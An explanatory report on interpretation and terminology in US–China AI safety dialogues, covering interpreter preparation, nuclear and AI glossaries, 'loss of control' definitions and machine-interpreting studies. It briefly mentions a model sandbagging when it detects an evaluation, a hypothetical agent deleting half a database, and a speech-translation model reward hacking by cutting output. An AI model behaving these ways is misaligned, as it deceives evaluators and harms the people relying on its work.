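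That kind of clumsiness is useful. If an interpreter says "scalable... regulation, or maybe oversight", an American who knows the field will realise what the speaker meant, and one who doesn't can ask. If she confidently says "scalable regulation", the Americans have no reason to doubt her. They may spend ten minutes arguing against a law that nobody proposed, while the Chinese side wonders why they object to a research topic.

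Interpreters still have good reasons to avoid hesitating. Listeners lose patience with a halting voice and may start to doubt even the parts that were interpreted correctly. Interpreters also hesitate when they are tired or looking for an elegant phrase, so a pause doesn't always mean that a term is in doubt. The organiser can help by telling participants at the start that the interpreters will flag doubtful terms, and that doing so is part of good interpreting.

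### One sentence in three versions

Suppose an American engineer presents the results of a test for dangerous abilities and says: "When the model can tell it's in an eval, it sandbags, so treat the score as a lower bound." By a lower bound she means that the model's real ability is at least as high as its score. The sentence takes about eight seconds. Three interpreters might render it like this:

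| Chinese | Back-translation | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| 模型一旦识别出自己在接受评估，就会故意表现得差一些，所以它的实际能力至少有这个分数这么高 | "Once the model recognises that it is undergoing evaluation, it deliberately does somewhat worse, so its real ability is at least as high as this score" | No |
| 模型在测试时会故意藏拙，所以这个分数只能算能力的下限 | "At test time the model deliberately hides its ability, so this score is only a lower limit on its ability" | Somewhat |
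| 模型在评估环境中表现较差，所以这个分数是最低要求 | "The model does worse in the evaluation environment, so this score is the minimum requirement" | Badly |

The version with 测试时 ("at test time") keeps the sandbagging and the lower bound but loses the condition. A Chinese engineer would think the model hides its ability in every test, and might not see the point of designing tests that look like ordinary use. A worse misreading is possible, because in machine learning "test time" also means any time a trained model is running. The Chinese summary uses 测试时 in that sense for the extra computation that newer models use when answering. An engineer who takes it that way would conclude that the model also holds back with ordinary users.

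The version with 最低要求 ("minimum requirement") is the shortest and perhaps the smoothest, but it omits the deception. The engineer would suspect a fault in the test set-up and mistake the score for a pass mark. The engineer would also think the model performs badly on tests, when it may be hiding a dangerous ability.

The accurate version takes around nine seconds and is the only one longer than the original. The other two take between five and six seconds, which makes them tempting to an interpreter when the speaker is already on her next slide.

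### Preparing the interpreters

An interpreter who saw the sentence the day before can do better: 模型发现是测试就装弱，真实能力至少这么高 ("if the model notices that it's a test, it plays weak; its real ability is at least this high"). This version keeps everything that matters and takes about four seconds to say. Few people could come up with it while listening to the next sentence.

To prepare, the interpreter needs the slides and any papers behind them several days ahead. Speakers can help by spelling out acronyms and marking sentences where a small change in wording would matter, such as those with "lower bound" or "can't rule out". A Chinese speaker can write "safety" or "security" next to each 安全, which can mean either. For background, the interpreter can read a Chinese survey of alignment research, or preferably two, to see where the terms differ. An agreed word list also helps, if the two sides have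 one.

A 15-minute briefing with each speaker can cover what the slides leave out. The interpreter can ask which Chinese term the speaker's laboratory uses for reward hacking, whether "the policy" is a rule or part of a model, and which term the speaker most wants translated correctly. She also gets used to the speaker's accent. Some speakers will resist sharing their slides in advance because they finish them the night before or don't want unpublished results to leave their laboratory. An interpreter who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the slides on paper at the venue.

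Experiments suggest that preparation helps interpreters, although none appear to have used AI safety material. *The role of advance preparation in simultaneous interpreting* (Díaz-Galaz, Padilla and Bajo, 2015) compared professionals and students who interpreted specialised speeches with and without preparation. With preparation, both groups interpreted difficult passages more accurately and followed the speaker more closely. In *Corpus-based terminological preparation for simultaneous interpreting* (Xu, 2018), trainees working between English and Chinese got more terms right when they had used software to collect terms from related texts beforehand. At the UN space committee, the interpreter was also more accurate on terms when she had the script.

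Preparation won't prevent every error, since even the experienced interpreters Gile studied made mistakes with words they knew. But an interpreter who doesn't have to search for a translation of "sandbagging" has more attention left for the hedge before it.

Organisers who can't find an interpreter with a background in machine learning may want to use a bilingual researcher instead. She will know what sandbagging is and notice a wrong number when it makes a result implausible, but she probably hasn't practised listening and speaking at once, or taking notes for consecutive interpreting. She may summarise the parts that interest her, or quietly repair an argument she considers weak. If she belongs to one of the delegations, she can't take part in the discussion while she interprets, and the other side may wonder whether she is being fair.

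No published study seems to have compared professional interpreters with researchers who interpret in AI talks. Their different training would probably lead them to make different mistakes. Given "we can't rule out that the model sandbags", a professional interpreter would probably keep "can't rule out" and stumble over "sandbags", while a researcher would get "sandbags" right and might drop "can't rule out".

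A bilingual researcher can work alongside the interpreters. In a consecutive session, she can sit beside the interpreter and pass notes with the right terms. In a simultaneous session, she can listen to the original in one ear and the interpretation in the other, and ask the chair to stop for a serious error. The organiser still has to pay for interpreters, but may need only one researcher for the whole meeting. She should be someone whom both delegations trust and who doesn't expect to say much herself.

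## Shared glossaries, from nuclear talks to AI

An interpreter can prepare much better if the two delegations have defined their terms in writing. American and Chinese nuclear scientists did this in the 2000s for about 1,000 terms. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has done it for AI since 2024, with far fewer terms and a different method. Both projects grew out of Track II talks between the two countries, so they are unusually direct evidence of what a glossary can do.

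### How the nuclear scientists worked

The Committee on International Security and Arms Control, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, had been meeting the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control for almost 20 years. The two groups had interpreters and bilingual members. In the preface to the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, Ming-Shih Lu and Tian Dongfeng, who led the glossary teams, write that the two sides still often understood the same term differently.

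The groups decided in April 2006 that a glossary was feasible. The Chinese side drew up a first list, and the teams worked on it by email and at joint meetings in September 2006 and March 2007. They sent a draft to six American and ten Chinese reviewers, finalized the text in November 2007 and published it in April 2008, as a book and online. The US Department of Energy funded the American work.

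The five Americans included the physicist Richard Garwin and Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard. Eight of the ten Chinese members worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, or at a Beijing institute for applied physics and computational mathematics.

Most of the terms, such as "nuclear winter" (核冬天), needed only a translation. When a term had one meaning in one language and several in the other, the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. They copied or adapted existing definitions where they could, preferring those from international documents, then those from government documents.

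When a term had several meanings even within one language, the teams printed them side by side. "Nuclear weapon" has four definitions, including one from NATO and one from Russia. NATO's covers the assembled explosive device, while Russia's also covers the means of delivering it, so two negotiators using the term could be counting different things.

The teams also had to separate two meanings of 安全, safety and security. They translated "nuclear weapon safety", which is about avoiding accidents, as 核武器安全性, and "nuclear weapon security", which is about preventing unauthorised use, as 核武器保安性. Yet the book still uses the ordinary term 核安全 for both "nuclear security", in its Chinese title, and "nuclear safety", in an entry that gives the name of a convention.

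### Kulacki's criticism

Gregory Kulacki, then China project manager at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticised the glossary at an event summarised in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Making the U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (2011). He said the two sides had failed to agree on several key concepts, such as the difference between "limited" and "minimal" deterrence.

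"Minimum deterrence" and "limited deterrence" imply different arsenals. The glossary defines minimum deterrence as threatening just enough damage to prevent an attack, with as few nuclear weapons as possible. On one account, limited deterrence requires the ability to fight a nuclear war, hurting the enemy at every stage of escalation so that it can't win. A country would probably need more weapons, and more kinds of them, to do this.

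The teams defined "minimum deterrence". In the entry for "limited deterrence", they wrote that there was no consensus, then described the war-fighting version and another use of the term, for France's nuclear force. This is less of a failure than Kulacki's remark suggests, because Lu and Tian had said that where the sides couldn't agree on a meaning, each should at least understand how the other used the word. An American who looks up 有限威慑 ("limited deterrence") learns to ask which version the speaker means, but not which one China has adopted.

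Kulacki's more serious complaint is that the Second Artillery, the branch of the Chinese military that then operated the country's land-based missiles, had not worked with the defence industry on nuclear terminology. Chinese participants in the talks therefore didn't always use words the way Chinese military texts did, and American diplomats and analysts grew suspicious. The published list of authors and reviewers supports him, since it includes one reviewer from the military's General Armament Department but identifies nobody with the Second Artillery.

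An invitation might not have been enough. Li Bin of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke at the same event, thought the missile force avoided nuclear dialogues because it lacked confidence. Its people were trained as soldiers rather than scientists, and the force had little experience discussing nuclear policy. Kulacki used one of the force's classified textbooks to work out Chinese policy, and concluded that China kept a small arsenal off alert, for retaliation only.

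Some disagreements had nothing to do with vocabulary. The glossary pairs "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" with 不首先使用核武器 without defining it, presumably because nobody needed a definition. According to Kulacki, American analysts understood China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first but discounted it.

### Did the work itself help?

The best evidence that the nuclear project helped cooperation is a later glossary of key nuclear terms, which the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain delivered to a 2015 conference on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Academies credit the project with leading to this glossary. If they are right, scientists who couldn't commit their governments to anything started work that the five governments finished. But the National Academies ran the project themselves, and their assessment doesn't explain how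 one glossary led to the other.

Lu and Tian expected officials, academics and security specialists to use the book, and its first Chinese printing ran to 2,000 copies. There appears to be no published record of how often negotiators or interpreters consulted it.

People who worked on the AI glossary also speak well of the effort. Xiao Qian, a member of the Chinese terminology group, lists clarifying terms among the subjects of Track II talks and argues that such exchanges reduce misunderstanding (Xiao et al., 2026). A podcast Xiao hosted, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), also had a segment on shared terminology. These are participants' opinions, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who had read the glossaries understood each other better.

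### From one AI glossary to two

The AI teams first meant to follow the nuclear example. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) describes a video meeting on 19 September 2023 where experts discussed 25 terms that both sides had listed and planned to release a joint glossary.

On 30 August 2024, the two sides published two glossaries instead of a joint one, according to the Brookings Institution (2024). In a parallel glossary, each side defines the same terms in its own way and doesn't have to accept the other's definitions. Neither side appears to have explained why it gave up the joint version. Agreement may have been too slow, or the teams may have decided that they would learn more from their differences.

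Allies have managed to agree on AI terms. Experts from the European Union and the United States wrote a common list, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For the second edition, they added 13 terms and amended 24, so they spent much of their effort revising definitions they had already agreed on.

The Chinese half of the parallel glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 numbered entries, half of them on weapons, robots and unmanned vehicles. The 14-member working group included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, but nobody from an AI company. The group took some definitions from the Chinese military's dictionary of terms, which partly addresses Kulacki's complaint about the nuclear glossary. The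 Americans also borrowed from Pentagon documents, but warned that none of their definitions was official.

The teams turned to risk at their 12th round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each side then defined nine of them. Brookings added its nine on 15 March, including "catastrophic risk", "strategic stability" and "AI controllability".

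On 20 January 2026 both sides published a definition of "loss of control". Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that terminology related to the term was still one of the main subjects when more than 40 participants met in Munich three weeks later. In June, Xiao and colleagues counted three terminology reports from each side, which matches the releases of 2024, 2025 and January 2026. There appear to have been no later additions.

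### Loss of control

The Chinese definition comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and had to build one.

| | American experts | Li Qiang |
|---|---|---|
| The system | No separate condition | Doesn't operate according to the goals people intended |
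| The people | Can't "direct or oversee" it | Can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
| How the conditions combine | Only the people's failure counts | Either failure is enough |
| Causes mentioned | Misalignment, or an ability to deceive, improve itself or copy itself | Mismatched goals, poor management of resources, or "evolutionary drift" |
| Also included | Nothing further | Extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |

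Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy a database and it deletes half the records before an engineer notices and stops it within a minute. Li's definition counts this as a loss of control because the agent didn't do what people intended, but the American definition doesn't, because the engineer could still direct the agent. Li's definition also covers a terrorist getting a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin, which most American researchers would instead call misuse.

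A bilingual word list would correctly give 失控 as the Chinese for "loss of control", but it would hide all of these differences. Those differences could soon matter in the two governments' new channel for AI incidents. If officials agreed to report every "loss of control" and each side used its own experts' definition, the Chinese would report the deleted database and the Americans wouldn't. Each could then accuse the other of misusing the channel.

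Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps plan the group's military actions and also funds, trains or equips it. "Effective control" over a particular act requires proof that the state ordered it. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy. A military could then have overall control of a system that attacked the wrong ship, but not effective control of the attack. The American entry is about what people can still do to the system and doesn't cover this question of legal responsibility.

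### Human control and autonomous weapons

The American experts use two American scholars' definition of "meaningful human control". Under this definition, a weapon's operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using it and know enough about the target and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators must be trained. The Chinese experts note that the phrase isn't an official military term. They understand it to mean that a person confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes.

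An operator might study an area carefully, establish that only enemy tanks are there, and launch a well-tested drone that picks one to strike ten minutes later. That could satisfy the American definition but not the Chinese one, since nobody confirmed the strike. Another operator might press "confirm" at every step without looking at the screen. Read literally, the Chinese definition would allow this and the American one wouldn't.

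After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Bessent described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. To make that more precise, officials would have to decide whether taking part means being well informed, confirming each strike, or both.

The entries on autonomous weapons differ even more. The Americans define such a weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human help once somebody has activated it, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts quote their government's position, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

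- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes at any time during its mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns and extends its functions beyond what people predicted.

A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch is autonomous under the American definition but not unacceptable under the Chinese one, because somebody can stop it. Suppose an American proposes banning autonomous weapons and a Chinese participant replies that China also supports a ban on the unacceptable ones. They may seem close to a deal, but the Chinese ban would cover few weapons, if any, that a military would want to build. Someone who has read both glossary entries would notice this. If the teams had tried to write a joint definition, they might have hidden the gap behind vague wording or never finished.

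Even with parallel definitions, people drafting a joint statement still have to choose words that both sides can sign. The definitions also help only those who read both.

### What a glossary can do during a meeting

Suppose an American tells a meeting, "We had no loss-of-control incidents this year." A Chinese engineer who has heard about the deleted database concludes that she is lying. The interpreter can't prevent this, since 失控 is the correct translation of "loss of control". If the engineer has read both glossaries, he can ask whether she counts cases where somebody stopped the system in time.

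An interpreter has to read the glossary's definitions beforehand. The American definition of "loss of control" is 29 words long and would take about 12 seconds to read aloud, so she can't consult it while she works. She can learn which pairs of terms are safe and mark the ones on which the sides differ. A chair with the same list can stop the discussion and ask what a speaker means.

A glossary also records only how its authors use a word. The American experts define an "existential risk" as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable, even temporarily. They cite a book about American defence planning in the 1960s. AI safety researchers usually mean human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An interpreter who learned the Brookings definition could therefore misunderstand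 a computer scientist who used the term as AI safety researchers do. Americans who relied on the nuclear glossary could misread a text by the Second Artillery in much the same way.

Hedges are even harder to put in a glossary. The teams could define "sabotage", but not how much doubt a speaker means by "may not be sabotage". A glossary also doesn't solve the problem of speakers talking too fast for interpreters.

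### New terms arrive faster than definitions

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams added ten terms in the 17 months after August 2024. The glossary still has no separate entries for sandbagging, scheming, elicitation, reward hacking, alignment, interpretability, safety or security. This is partly because the dialogue is about national security, so its members had more use for "unmanned surface vessel" than for "reward hacking". Adding the eight missing terms at the same pace would take more than a year.

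A new word can reach a meeting long before a working group has defined it. Chinese officials and companies adopted 词元 for "token" within months in 2026, and the White House renamed AI "super intelligence" in a single announcement. Nobody appears to have counted how many terms AI researchers coin each year, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

The teams could work faster. They have met about twice a year since 2019, so defining nine terms at every meeting, as they did in Munich, would add about 18 a year. That would leave less time for everything else, and the February 2026 round shows that one difficult term can need more discussion even after both sides have defined it.

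Translating terms without defining them is much quicker. The nuclear teams settled about 1,000 terms in 19 months, or more than 50 a month, because they planned to define only about 100. An AI dialogue could likewise keep a list of translations, updated from the speakers' slides before each meeting, and fully define only words such as 失控 that the two sides are likely to understand differently.

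## How machine interpreting works and how accurate it is

An organiser who can't find or afford human interpreters can use machine interpreting, which is live speech translation by computer, delivered as captions or a synthetic voice. It costs little and doesn't get tired. Nobody appears to have published a test of it in an AI safety dialogue, but one recent study compared it with human interpreters on related material: a British prime minister's speech on AI safety and an interview with the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

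### Cascade and end-to-end systems

A cascade system works in separate steps. Suppose an American says, "We can't rule out that the model sandbags." Speech recognition turns the sound into English text and adds punctuation. A translation program then turns the text into Chinese, and if listeners want audio, a third program reads the Chinese aloud.

Each program receives only the output of the one before it. If speech recognition transcribes "we can't rule out" as "we can rule out", the translation program receives a normal English sentence and translates it accurately, so the Chinese contains no sign of the mistake.

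A misplaced full stop can do similar damage. Yuanyuan Ding, an associate professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, gives an example in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that the UK was well placed to create the world's first AI safety institute. One system ended the sentence after "create". In its Chinese version, Sunak praised the UK's advantages in innovation, and "the world's first AI safety institute" was left on its own.

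In an end-to-end system, one model translates the source speech directly into speech or text in another language. It receives the sound in short chunks, combines each chunk with everything before it, and then either produces the next piece of translation or waits for more speech. Because it doesn't have to settle on an English text first, it can still use the rest of the sentence to interpret an unclear word. It can also use tone of voice, which a transcript loses. It still makes mistakes, and they are harder to trace without a transcript.

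Most commercial products have used the cascade design, though end-to-end models are now reaching the market. Users can't always tell which they have, because some end-to-end models also display a transcript.

### How the software decides when to speak

Interpreting software, like a human interpreter, has to choose how far to stay behind the speaker. The simplest rule is a fixed distance, say five words. That works for "The test failed again last night" but not for the Chinese version of "We assessed the model's internet access during deployment", where "assessed" comes last. After five words, the software has to produce an English verb the speaker hasn't said yet.

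An adaptive system waits longer for some sentences than for others. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained one. The developers first trained the model on human-annotated examples, then trained it further by scoring each chunk of its output. A chunk scored points for silence if the example translation was silent at that point. Otherwise, it scored points for containing speech, being accurate, keeping to the right format and not running much longer than the example. A separate score for the whole recording rewarded accuracy and penalised long average waits.

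These rewards can conflict. When the developers rewarded only the length of the speech, the model cut its speaking time by about a third, partly by leaving things out, and its score on an automatic measure of English-to-Chinese quality fell from 58 to 46. This is a case of reward hacking. When the developers also rewarded accuracy, the score returned to 58.

Some captioning systems show a provisional translation and revise it as more speech arrives. A reader may see "we restricted" change to "we assessed" two seconds later, or may have already looked away and miss the correction. A system that outputs synthetic speech can only correct a word it has already spoken by adding a spoken correction.

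### Current systems and their makers' claims

In July 2025, ByteDance released Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, an end-to-end system that translates between English and Chinese and imitates the speaker's voice. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate on 7 May. It translates from more than 70 languages into 13. At the announced price of $0.034 a minute, 18 hours of discussion over three days would cost about $37.

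Google launched Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in June 2026. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, it produces continuous speech in more than 70 languages, a few seconds behind the speaker. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists a preview version for developers from August.

ByteDance made the boldest claim, that its system was "approaching human-level accuracy". To test this, the company had people judge how many fragments of meaning the system conveyed from long recordings of mostly unprepared speech.

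| | Captions | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 79.5% | 67.8% |
| English to Chinese | 70.1% | 64.7% |

The voice scores are lower partly because a fragment also failed if it came too late or was hard to understand. The system did far better than the other commercial systems, the best of which scored 53.2% and 42.0% for captions. But its own maker counted about three in ten fragments in the Chinese captions as failures. The results compare the system only with other software, so they don't show how close it came to human interpreters on the same recordings.

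ByteDance also advertised a delay of about three seconds, but in its own tests on long recordings, the synthetic voice was on average 4.8 seconds behind the speaker in Chinese and 5.2 in English. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) reports delays of 5.3 seconds into Chinese and 9.4 seconds into Japanese, using talks from a computational linguistics conference. A Chinese listener would be only slightly further behind than with a human interpreter, but a Japanese listener would often miss the chance to reply.

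### Five systems against 26 interpreters

Ding tested the systems in Tencent Meeting and Microsoft Teams, along with three products sold for interpreting (Youdao, iFlyrec and ByteDance's Doubao). Ding labels them Systems A to E in the results, without revealing which is which. The human interpreters were 14 professionals, who averaged about ten years' experience, and 12 advanced students. All spoke Chinese as their first language.

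Everyone interpreted from English into Chinese. The prepared speech was one Sunak gave in October 2023. The unscripted material was an interview that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to the Wall Street Journal in Davos in January 2026. Ding slowed both recordings by 10%, to about 140 words a minute for Sunak and 170 for Amodei, and used two parts of each, about seven minutes long.

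Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each part into about 25 segments with one main message each. An error was major if it distorted, contradicted or left out the main message, and minor if it affected only the details. The score was

major errors + minor errors ÷ 5,

so a lower score is better. Ding chose the 5 after asking ten working interpreters how many minor errors do as much harm as a major one. Weights of 3 and 10, or counting only major errors, gave much the same pattern.

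| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Worst system | 29.8 | 34.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Professionals (average) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students (average) | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| Interpreters the best system beat | 22 of 26 | 21 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 10 of 26 |

On the speech, the best system beat most of the professionals as well as the students (10 of the 14 on the first part and 9 on the second). On the interview, no system beat more than two of them. The choice of product also matters a lot, because two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four parts.

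The machines did less well on the quality of their Chinese. Even on the speech, the highest-scoring system beat only 11 of the 26 interpreters on each part, and on the interview no system beat any interpreter. Most of the systems translated Amodei's hesitations, including every "you know" and "I think", which interpreters usually left out.

The raters scored the interpreters mainly from audio recordings. They scored the machines from anonymous transcripts, mixed with transcripts of 20 human versions. They could probably still recognise some machine output, especially from the interview, where it was clumsier. If that made them stricter with the machines, the gap on the interview is smaller than it looks.

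### Machines distort and humans omit

Similar scores can result from very different mistakes. On the second part of the speech, the best system made 5 major and 10 minor errors. Minor errors count one-fifth as much as major ones, so its score was 5 + 10 ÷ 5 = 7. Four of the major errors and nine of the minor ones changed the meaning. One interpreter scored 7.2, mostly for omissions, losing two main messages and 14 smaller details or list items, while the machine lost one main message and no details. When Sunak listed growth, jobs and change in one sentence, interpreters often dropped an item, while the strongest systems generally kept all three.

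In the first part of the interview, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning. Four human interpreters with similar total scores averaged fewer than six, but each left out three to eight main messages, while no machine left out more than one.

Amodei said that models were getting more capable every few months and added, "that march has just been constant". Four of the five systems translated "march" as 三月, the month of March, but none of the 26 interpreters did.

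Amodei also mentioned "engineering leads within Anthropic" who had stopped writing code. One system transcribed "leads" as "leaks" and put a question mark in the wrong place. Its Chinese translation became a statement that engineering information had leaked inside Anthropic, with a question about who was responsible. A human interpreter might also mishear "leads", but would probably realise from the rest of the sentence that Amodei was talking about people. In a safety dialogue, a Chinese participant who read those captions could go home wrongly believing that Anthropic had had a security breach.

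The best system also combined the words of two speakers. A guest said, "thank you for having me", and the host answered, "Not at all." In the Chinese caption, this became thanks to the host for not having the guest attend in person. None of the five systems marked a change of speaker in its translation, which would cause trouble at a table of 20 people.

The systems also made strange errors on the prepared speech. One of the weakest translated a mention of Sycamore, Google's quantum computer, as a sentence about Google becoming a towering tree. Even the better systems misrecognised "raw" in "raw computing power" and translated it as "real" or "rule-based". A human interpreter unsure of "raw" could have said just "computing power".

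The raters traced the major errors by comparing them with the English transcripts on the screen. In the second part of the speech, four of the best system's five major errors began with speech recognition, but in the first part of the interview, only about a fifth did. The rest, like "march", were bad translations of a correct transcript. Better microphones would help with a prepared speech, but wouldn't solve most of the best system's problems with a conversation.

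A distortion is usually more dangerous than an omission because it leaves people believing something false, such as that there was a leak at Anthropic, with no reason to check. Ding makes this argument too, but didn't test what listeners understood. Some omissions also distort, since leaving out "didn't" reverses a claim and leaving out "may" overstates it.

### What would change in a safety dialogue

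Ding's study differs from a real dialogue in several ways. Three of these differences make the machines look better, one makes them look worse, and the rest could do either.

| In the study | Likely difference in a safety dialogue |
|---|---|
| Native speakers with standard accents | Machines do worse; interpreters probably do too, but can ask or use context |
| Little specialist vocabulary | Both make more mistakes; unclear who loses more |
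| Interpreters learned the topic on arrival | Interpreters with slides and a word list do better |
| One recording of each type | Could shift the results either way |
| Software from February 2026 | Newer versions do better |
| Only English into Chinese | Unknown for the other direction |
| Final captions, with no score for delay | Machines do worse when people have to reply in real time |

Specialist vocabulary could favour either machines or human interpreters. The term "reward hacking" probably appears more often in a large model's training text than in anything most interpreters have read or heard. But the newest terms may be missing from that text, while an interpreter could learn them the evening before a meeting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the model card for Google's system, gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which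 was before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute and more than a year before Chinese officials adopted 词元 for "token".

The machines may have struggled with the interview because Amodei was unscripted, because he spoke faster than Sunak, or because he shared the conversation with someone else. With only one recording of each type, it is hard to tell which. A second-language speaker who talks slowly and takes turns might cause fewer problems, though the accent could still cause some. The opening statements in a dialogue resemble Sunak's speech, but the discussion afterwards is closer to the interview, so the interview results are probably the better guide.

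In ByteDance's own results, its captions were more accurate from Chinese into English on the long recordings, but more accurate from English into Chinese on a set of the company's internal recordings, by 76% to 71%. Human results could also differ for Chinese into English, because Ding's interpreters worked into their first language and many would find it harder to produce English at the same speed.

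Ding tested older software, which is the main reason to expect better results now. OpenAI and Google have since released new systems that may well have narrowed the gap on unscripted speech, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them. Without new tests, it is unclear whether they have closed the gap or still make errors such as translating "march" as a month.

### Other comparisons

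A live test in Warsaw in June 2025 gave a worse result for machines. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used a 40-minute lecture on Japan and questions from the audience. Two EU-accredited interpreters, two students and two commercial systems interpreted the event between Polish and English at the same time.

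In samples totalling 2,073 words, the accredited interpreters made 11 errors and the students 27, while the two machine systems made 53 and 51. These totals count minor and serious errors equally, but a larger share of the machines' errors were also serious. One system began referring to a Japanese woman as a man halfway through a sentence, and the other's synthetic voice read out the word "dot".

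*Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) found fewer errors in machine interpreting of European Parliament speeches than in the official human interpreting. It compared about 17 minutes of official interpreting from English into Greek with a machine version. The human version had 49 errors, including 31 omissions, while the machine version had 28 errors and no omissions. The number of major errors was similar, with four in the human version and three in the machine version.

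However, that study used DeepL, a program for written text, to translate finished transcripts, so it didn't have to keep up with a speaker. Ioannidis presents this as a best case for the translation step, and was also the only person who marked the errors. DeepL still missed some of what the speakers intended. A member of parliament said she wished she could thank the Council, one of the EU's institutions, but was sorry. The interpreter made her criticism clear in Greek, but DeepL's literal translation did not. Participants in a dialogue between rival powers would want to know whether such a remark was an apology or a complaint.

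Pan and Seeber (2026) compared four machine systems with professional interpreters in five target languages. According to Ding, the machines covered more of what the speakers said, but the measure could count an interpreter's sensible shortening as an omission. The material was re-enacted scenes from a prepared conference roundtable, and experts rated only the human versions. The study therefore supports the claim that machines leave out less, but it provides little evidence of how often they get the meaning wrong.

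The type of speech helps explain why these results differ. Machines did best with prepared speeches, especially when they had a complete transcript, and worst in live, unscripted talk. Fantinuoli (2025), in *Interpreting without intelligence*, likewise argues that machines could plausibly match competent interpreters in the short term only for particular language pairs in well-defined, predictable settings. A dispute about whether a model is hiding its abilities is not predictable. Fantinuoli also warns against judging the technology by its present faults, because later systems will probably be better.

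### Why automatic scores mislead

Developers often measure their systems automatically because expert raters are slow and expensive. The best-known measure, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in the output also appear in a human translation. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, point out that such scores were meant only to help developers see whether a change had improved a system.

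Scoring a machine translation by how many words it shares with a human translation can favor an incorrect translation. Suppose a human translates a Chinese sentence as "We cannot rule out that the model hides its ability." A system that produces "We can rule out that the model hides its ability" matches nine of the ten words but reverses the meaning. "It's possible that the model is hiding what it can do" has the right meaning, but only three of its eleven words match.

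Newer measures such as COMET use a trained model to estimate quality instead of counting matching words, but they can still penalise an interpreter for shortening a sentence. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how automatic measures and professional interpreters ranked six commercial systems. For English into Chinese, COMET's ranking agreed with the interpreters' on only nine of the 15 possible pairs of systems, barely better than chance. BLEU's ranking, despite that measure's faults, agreed on 12.

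Yan and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, designed an alternative in which a language model checks facts, events, logic and fluency separately. The method agreed with the interpreters on all 15 pairs into Chinese and 11 of the 15 into English. But the team had no separate set of recordings to confirm this on, and the method was not clearly better than COMET-type measures at scoring individual translations.

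Other automatic scoring methods have similar limits. In *Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting* (Wang and Wang, 2025), scores from language models had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, so they accounted for about 44% of the variation in those ratings (0.66 squared).

A high score can also lead to an overstated claim. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English news translation had reached human parity. Critics replied that the professional translations in Microsoft's own experiment contained significantly fewer errors, and that judging sentences without their context had affected the results. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, calls the equivalent problem in interpreting an "accuracy illusion", in which a system scores well for accuracy but doesn't help people hold a conversation. An organiser who sees "95%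 accurate" in an advertisement should ask who rated the system, what the speakers were talking about and whether anybody had to answer them.

### Accents and mixed languages

An English-language dialogue with Chinese participants includes many accents that weren't in Ding's recordings. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its system can have trouble detecting the language when people have non-native accents or switch languages quickly. If the software mistakes a researcher's accented English for another language, it may garble the whole sentence, which could be worse than getting one word wrong.

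AI researchers commonly switch languages mid-sentence. A Chinese engineer might say 这个 eval 的 score 不太可靠 ("this eval's score isn't very reliable"). A bilingual interpreter would find this ordinary, but software designed for one language at a time may transcribe "eval" as Chinese syllables.

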